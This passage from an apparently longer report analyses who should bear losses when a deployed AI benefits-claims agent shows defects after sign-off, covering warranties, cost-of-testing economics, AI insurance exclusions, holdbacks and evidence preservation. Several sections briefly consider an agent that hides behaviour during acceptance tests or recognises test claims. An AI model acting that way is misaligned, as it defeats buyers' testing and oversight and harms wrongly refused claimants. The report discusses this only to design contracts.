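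| EU model clauses | None directly; the main contract must supply a remedy | Continuing risk management, documentation and audits |
| AI Act monitoring | None; regulators can order corrections and impose fines | Monitoring, incident reports and reassessment after a substantial modification |
| Product Liability Directive | Injured people, and owners of private property and data | Liability for updates within the manufacturer's control |

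## Who should bear the loss from defects found after sign-off?

The benefits agency may have to spend $6 million reviewing old decisions because of a flaw that neither it nor the seller knew about on 1 March. The law on latent defects differs so much between countries that it is little help in deciding who ought to pay. The seller could bear such losses, the buyer could bear them once the system has passed a fair test, or each could bear the losses it was able to control. The choice affects only how much of its own loss the agency can recover, because in all three cases it still owes benefits to the people it wrongly refused.

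### Three ways to divide the loss

The case for making the seller pay is that the flaw was in the system when the seller sold it. The seller chose and configured the model, and can often correct a fault once for every customer. It can also spread the cost of rare failures over all its sales, whereas one failure could ruin a buyer. But the seller's liability would then depend on what its customers do with the system, perhaps for years.

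If the buyer bears the loss, both sides know when the seller's responsibility ends, so the seller can charge less and the buyer decides how much to test. Under section 46.803 of *FAR Overhaul*, the US government generally acts as its own insurer when a defect in accepted supplies damages other government property, and relieves the contractor of liability. The government is large enough to absorb these losses, so it would gain little by paying contractors to bear them. But it gives no relief if it can keep the contractor liable without paying a higher price, or to the extent that the contractor's insurance covers the loss. The policy also excludes information technology and commercial products, so it would probably not protect the seller of a benefits agent.

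A more serious problem is that this allocation rewards the seller for passing the test. If the seller's liability ends after 3,000 successful claims, the seller has a reason to prepare the agent for claims like those and much less reason to look for faults the test would miss.

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a law firm's blog post from September 2026, proposes a third allocation, in which the vendor bears the risks of producing the work and the customer bears the risks of using it. In one example, a vendor that writes software with AI coding tools is responsible for a security flaw present at delivery. If the customer modifies the code without checking it again, or runs it in an untested environment, the customer bears the risk of doing so. In another example, a vendor uses AI to build a financial model. The vendor must build it to the specification, and the customer bears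 the loss if the customer supplied bad data or acted without a sign-off that the contract required.

This is a proposal for negotiators, not a statement of the law, and Morgan Lewis acknowledges that the market has not settled on one approach. The firm mainly discusses work that a vendor produces using AI, so applying the idea to an AI system the buyer runs every day extends it. But federal warranty policy already makes a similar distinction. If the government specifies the design, the contractor's warranty usually covers only materials, workmanship and departures from the specification. If the contractor chose the design, the warranty also covers the design's usefulness.

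The table applies the three allocations to possible causes of the October refusals.

| Cause of the refusals | Seller bears latent defects | Buyer bears them after a fair test | Each bears what it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the model that the test missed | Seller | Buyer | Seller |
| An instruction the agency added in June | Usually the buyer | Buyer | Buyer |
| A claim form the agency introduced in July | Seller, if the contract covered ordinary revisions | Buyer | Disputed |
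| Behaviour the model hid during the test | Seller | Disputed, because the test may not have been fair | Seller, although only the developer may have controlled it |

The control principle is hard to apply to the July form because the agency controls the form, but the seller controls how well the agent handles unfamiliar forms. If every change counted as an "untested environment", the seller would escape liability for most latent defects, since they nearly always appear in circumstances that nobody tested.

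### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Economists usually recommend placing a loss on the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. Suppose a seller supplies the same AI system to 50 buyers, and a flaw has a 5 per cent chance of costing each one $10 million. The expected loss is $500,000 per buyer, or $25 million in total. The seller can halve the chance for every buyer with one $100,000 test programme. A buyer would have to spend $150,000 to get the same protection on its own.

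| Who tests | Cost of testing | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $25 million | $25 million |
| Every buyer | $7.5 million | $12.5 million | $20 million |
| The seller | $100,000 | $12.5 million | $12.6 million |

If the buyers bear the loss, each has good reason to test, because it spends $150,000 to avoid an expected loss of $250,000. Together they spend $7.5 million to learn what the seller could have learned for $100,000. If the seller bears the loss, it runs the test programme once.

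The buyers could in principle get the same result without making the seller liable, by each paying it $2,000 to run the programme. But they would need to organise themselves, and they couldn't easily check whether the seller had done the work well. Liability gives the seller its own reason to do it properly.

Now suppose the seller's tests make no difference, because the loss depends on how each buyer uses the system. A buyer that lets the agent refuse claims by itself has a 5 per cent chance of losing $10 million. If it pays $90,000 for caseworkers to review the refusals, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. The review reduces the expected loss by $450,000, so a buyer that bears the loss will pay for it, but if the seller covers the whole loss, the buyer saves $90,000 by skipping the review.

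Careful buyers would then help pay for careless buyers' losses. If ten of the 50 skip the review, the seller's expected liability is $7 million, or $140,000 per buyer. Each of the 40 careful buyers accounts for only $50,000 of the $7 million. They would do better with a cheaper contract that has no cover, and if they left, the price for the remaining buyers would rise.

Most real cases combine the two. Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard*, modelled products whose performance depends on both the seller and the buyer, either of whom may take less care when the other bears the cost ("moral hazard"). Their analysis helps to explain why warranties usually cover only part of a loss.

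Suppose the seller's testing programme halves the chance of a loss and a buyer's review of refusals cuts it by 90 per cent. Once the seller has tested, a review lowers a buyer's expected loss from $250,000 to $25,000, a saving of $225,000. A review costs $90,000, so the buyer will pay for one only if it bears at least 40 per cent of any loss. If all 50 buyers review refusals, the seller's programme prevents $1.25 million of expected losses across them. The programme costs $100,000, so the seller will pay for it only if it bears at least 8 per cent of any loss. Both sides therefore have reason to take care if the seller bears between 8 and 60 per cent of any loss. If one side bears all of it, the other has no financial reason to take care.

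The wide range is encouraging, because real negotiators won't know these figures. They can also reduce the buyer's moral hazard by making the warranty conditional on the review. The seller of an ordinary product rarely sees how the customer treats it, but the seller of an agent can check its logs to see whether a caseworker opened a file before approving a refusal. The logs are weaker evidence of whether the caseworker thought about the decision.

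### Who knows more, and what does a warranty reveal?

The seller usually knows far more about the model, while the buyer knows more about its own claimants, forms and plans. This supports making each responsible for what it knows more about. In *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (2010), first published in 1981, George Priest describes a warranty as a contract that divides between manufacturer and consumer both the work of making a product last and the insurance against its failure. The seller of a benefits agent could warrant how the model handles foreign residence, and the agency could take responsibility for telling the seller about a new form.

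Buyers can also learn about quality from a warranty. Suppose 1 per cent of a careful seller's customers have a serious failure, compared with 10 per cent of a careless seller's, and a warranty pays $1 million for each failure. Offering it costs the careful seller an average of $10,000 per customer and the careless one $100,000. If customers will pay $30,000 extra for the warranty, only the careful seller gains by offering it, so buyers can take the offer as evidence that the seller is careful.

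The argument depends on buyers noticing failures and claiming for them. Golding's *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* points out that in the standard models, every customer claims, and examines what happens when some don't. In the example, if only one failure in five leads to a claim, the careless seller's cost falls to $20,000 and it can profitably offer the same warranty. Hidden behaviour makes unclaimed failures more likely, because people the agent wrongly refuses may never appeal, and the agency may never connect the wrongful refusals it does discover. A warranty on an AI system is therefore a better sign of quality if the buyer regularly samples decisions and the seller knows it.

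### The sellers' objections

Sellers object that liability for latent defects has no natural limit. Morgan Lewis note that such liability is hard to reconcile with the fees for a service, particularly if the damage appears long after delivery. This is a strong argument against unlimited liability, but a cap would largely meet it. In the 50-buyer example with no caseworker review, the test programme reduces each buyer's chance of a loss by 2.5 percentage points. Under a cap of C dollars per buyer, it saves the seller 50 × 0.025 × C, or 1.25C, on average. A cap of $80,000 is enough for this saving to cover the programme's $100,000 cost.

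A low cap gives the seller too little incentive to take more expensive precautions. If the cap equals the $4 million price, the seller will pay up to $5 million to halve the risk, although halving it is worth $12.5 million to the buyers. A low cap also leaves most of the loss uncompensated. Parties setting a cap should therefore consider what precautions they want the seller to take as well as how much the buyer could lose.

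Buyers will pay for the protection through higher prices, but without it they pay for the losses themselves. After testing, the seller would have to add about $252,000 to each price to cover $250,000 in expected losses and $2,000 for the programme. A buyer that did its own testing and bore its own losses would face an expected cost of $400,000. Seller liability becomes poor value when it covers losses the buyer could prevent more cheaply, or when the seller's insurer charges far more than the expected loss.

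Sellers also object to paying for losses from uses they never saw. They are right about uses outside the contract, such as having a claims agent draft dismissal letters. The objection is much weaker for an unusual claimant, because the agency doesn't choose who applies for benefits, and it paid for a system that could handle a variety of claims. Changes the agency makes deliberately are different, because it can tell the seller about them in advance and test them.

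### The buyers' objections

Buyers answer that they can't reasonably bear a risk in a system they can't inspect. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways that a buyer who controls only a model's outputs might correct unfair differences between groups. The tests used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and a model that predicts which students may drop out.

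The corrections moved errors from some groups to others but did not consistently reduce the differences between them. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already doing well, because they treated small groups as disadvantaged regardless of their results. McConvey and colleagues simulated the procurement limits at one college and used their own research model, so the exact results may not apply elsewhere. The results still give a benefits agency good reason to doubt that it could correct a flaw in a hosted model by adjusting the model's decisions afterwards. Under the control principle, the seller or developer should be responsible for such a flaw.

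Buyers also complain that they can't negotiate better terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77 per cent of the provisions were boilerplate, while 5.3 per cent concerned transparency and 2.4 per cent fairness and accountability. Some contracts last a decade or more. These figures don't prove that sellers refused better terms, since many agencies may never have asked for them. Either way, the argument that an agency "agreed" to bear the risk is less persuasive if neither side discussed it.

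Agencies could get better terms by buying together. Many states already use contracts that one state has negotiated and others can join. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same bad terms, but good terms could spread the same way. Fifty agencies that would each struggle to obtain a $100,000 test programme could demand it as a condition of a joint contract.

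### How insurers treat AI losses in 2026

Insurance could make it less important whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss, because either could pay a premium to pass it on. Until recently, many business policies covered AI losses by not mentioning them, an arrangement insurers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that this is now ending. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American policy wording introduced CG 40 47, an optional form for general liability policies that excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. An insurance lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use this form and two related ones.

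The exclusion matters less for the benefits agency's own losses, because review costs and unpaid benefits are mostly financial. For these, the seller would probably claim on its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional technology work. Such policies usually cover only claims made while they are in force. Coverage for a latent defect that appears in the fourth year therefore depends on the policy the seller holds then, and the insurer may have added an AI exclusion since the sale.

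Cyber insurance cover is also uncertain. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their existing terms rather than adding exclusions. But if an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may not treat it as a cyber event. The October refusals involved no hacker and no unauthorised access, so they would probably fall into this category.

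Other insurers are selling explicit cover. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding it to their main commercial policies while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe specialist policies with limits of up to $50 million, which they consider expensive, scarce and often narrow. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market.)

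Insurers worry most about many customers suffering the same failure at once. In the 50-buyer example without testing, an insurer can expect two or three losses and plan for them if the losses are independent. If one flaw in a shared model triggers all the losses together, there is a 5 per cent chance of a $500 million bill, of which a $50 million policy would pay a tenth. The expected loss is the same, but few sellers could survive the second case. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that failures of widely shared models were the only genuinely new limit on what insurers can cover. They worked from public descriptions of policies, so they could not tell which claims insurers would pay.

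Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model for now, because three developers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. This would remove the cover a consultancy needs most when it sells an agent built on someone else's model. To apply the exclusion, the insurer would have to show that the model, not the consultancy's instructions or software, caused the failure, which might mean running the failed prompts on the model alone. The insurer would therefore need the same logs and preserved versions as the agency.

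The way a policy counts losses can matter as much as its exclusions. Suppose the wrongful refusals affect 200 people at a cost of $30,000 each, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible for each loss. The insurer pays nothing if it treats them as 200 losses, but up to $5.95 million if it treats them as one loss with a single cause. The seller should settle this before buying the policy.

Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). A buyer should therefore ask to see the seller's policy, including the exclusions and the rules for counting losses, rather than assume that insurance backs the seller's promise.

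### Accepting the system only for stated contexts

The agency could accept the agent only for contexts that the contract lists, such as the current claim form, the current benefit rules and decisions that a caseworker approves. Before using it in a new context, the parties would test the agent again, and the agency would keep its right to reject it for that context. The contract should treat each context as a separate unit with its own price. Otherwise an American seller could argue that accepting part of the system meant accepting all of it.

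This works best for changes the agency makes on purpose. Before introducing the July form, it could test the agent on 500 claims at $20 each, for $10,000. If the agent made no serious errors, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that its serious error rate on such claims is no more than about six in 1,000. If the agent missed the residence table in the test, caseworkers could keep deciding those claims until the seller fixed the defect.

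Listing contexts in the contract works badly for unusual claimants, because nobody in March would have thought to list pension, disability and foreign residence as a separate context. If the contract required a test for every combination, the seller could use the list to avoid responsibility for ordinary claims. The parties should therefore define contexts by things the agency can choose, such as forms, connected systems and the agent's powers, and leave the seller responsible for how the system handles the variety of claimants within each context.

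The design offers almost no protection against hidden behaviour. An agent that recognises acceptance tests may recognise each new one too, unless the test claims look exactly like live ones. The design also causes delays and arguments over whether a small change creates a new context. A cautious agency might put off useful improvements to avoid another test.

### Longer warranties and holdbacks

A longer warranty for latent behaviour would protect the agency when a fault takes years to appear. If the warranty sets a maximum error rate on live claims, the agency doesn't have to prove what caused a fault or when it began. The warranty therefore helps with both unusual claimants and hidden behaviour, provided the use is within the contract and somebody notices the failure.

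*An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988) explains why warranty cover normally falls over time and ends long before the product wears out. The explanation involves balancing the seller's incentive to build well against the buyer's incentive to take care. An AI model doesn't wear out, so its age is a weaker reason to expect it to fail. But the buyer changes its own forms, instructions and connected systems over the years, and those changes may cause more of the later failures. A reasonable compromise would be full cover for two years, followed by cover only for faults that also appear when the failed case is rerun on the accepted version.

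*FAR Overhaul* bases the length of a warranty on factors including the item's useful life, and forbids extending liability for patent defects beyond a reasonable time after acceptance. It also normally makes the contractor pay for reinspecting items that the government reasonably expected to be defective. A buyer of AI could adapt that term to cover the review of old decisions, which accounts for most of the benefits agency's loss. The seller would charge for the promise and want a cap, and a small seller might decline to bid. The agency would also have to pay for the monitoring needed to enforce the warranty.

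A warranty is worth little if the seller has gone out of business, so some buyers also withhold part of the price. For AI risks such as data claims and privacy fines, Reed Smith recommends 18- to 24-month holdbacks, or escrows in which an independent party holds the money. This advice is for buying AI companies, so the periods are not a standard for procuring AI systems. The idea still applies fairly well to systems, because their buyers may also discover a problem long after paying.

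Suppose a latent fault has a 40 per cent chance of being discovered in any year of use. The chance of discovering it during the holdback would be about 12 per cent over 90 days, 54 per cent over 18 months and 64 per cent over 24 months. A two-year holdback would also cover two annual changes in benefit rates. But a holdback does not protect the buyer against behaviour that nobody notices before the money is released, and behaviour that depends on a rare trigger could easily go unnoticed for that long.

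If the agency held back 10 per cent of a $4 million price for two years, a seller that borrows at 8 per cent would pay about $64,000 in interest, which it would probably add to the price. The agency would still hold only $400,000 towards a $6 million review. Unlike money withheld under conditional acceptance, the holdback isn't tied to a known repair, so the contract must state what evidence allows the agency to keep it. The seller could offer a bank guarantee instead, which would let it keep its cash, but it would have to pay the bank's fee.

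### Preserved evidence and the burden of proof

Keeping the accepted version and the logs makes every other rule easier to apply, although it doesn't assign the loss to anyone. When the agent fails in a new context, the parties can replay the claim on the accepted version to find out whether it would have failed too. If there is a hidden trigger, the logs may contain the only examples of it. But they won't prevent the first failure, and they may omit something the agent read but the software didn't save.

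Storing the logs is cheap. If each claim produces 200 kilobytes of text, a million claims a year need about 200 gigabytes. Keeping an old model working costs more, because someone must maintain compatible software and rent suitable hardware for each replay. The logs also contain sensitive information about claimants, and a stored copy of a developer's weights is valuable to thieves. An independent custodian could reduce both sides' worries for a fee. A seller that rents its model from a developer can promise to keep the old version available only if the developer agrees.

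If only the seller holds the evidence, the contract could also shift part of the burden of proof to the seller. The agency would have to show that the agent failed within its agreed use. The seller would then have to show either that the accepted version did not have the fault or that the agency's changes caused it. If the seller had deleted that version or refused to produce it, the agency would win on that point.

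Suppose that in 100 disputes nobody can establish when the fault began, and that 70 of the faults were present at acceptance. If the buyer has the burden of proof, buyers lose all 100 disputes, including 70 they should have won. Shifting the burden to the seller means sellers lose all 100, but only 30 of those outcomes are wrong. The shift would produce more wrong outcomes, however, if most failures came from buyers' own changes, and nobody has reliable figures for AI systems. A better reason for shifting the burden is that it encourages sellers to keep the evidence, so fewer disputes have to be decided by the burden of proof.

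If the system fails in an unseen context, this reform would settle when the fault began but not whether the contract covered that context. It helps more with hidden behaviour, because the agency may never get access to the training records that could explain it. But honest sellers will sometimes pay for faults they didn't cause, or reveal trade secrets to avoid paying. A court or contract could limit this by letting an independent expert examine the records in confidence. If the agency runs the model on its own servers and keeps the only logs, there is little reason to move the burden to the seller.
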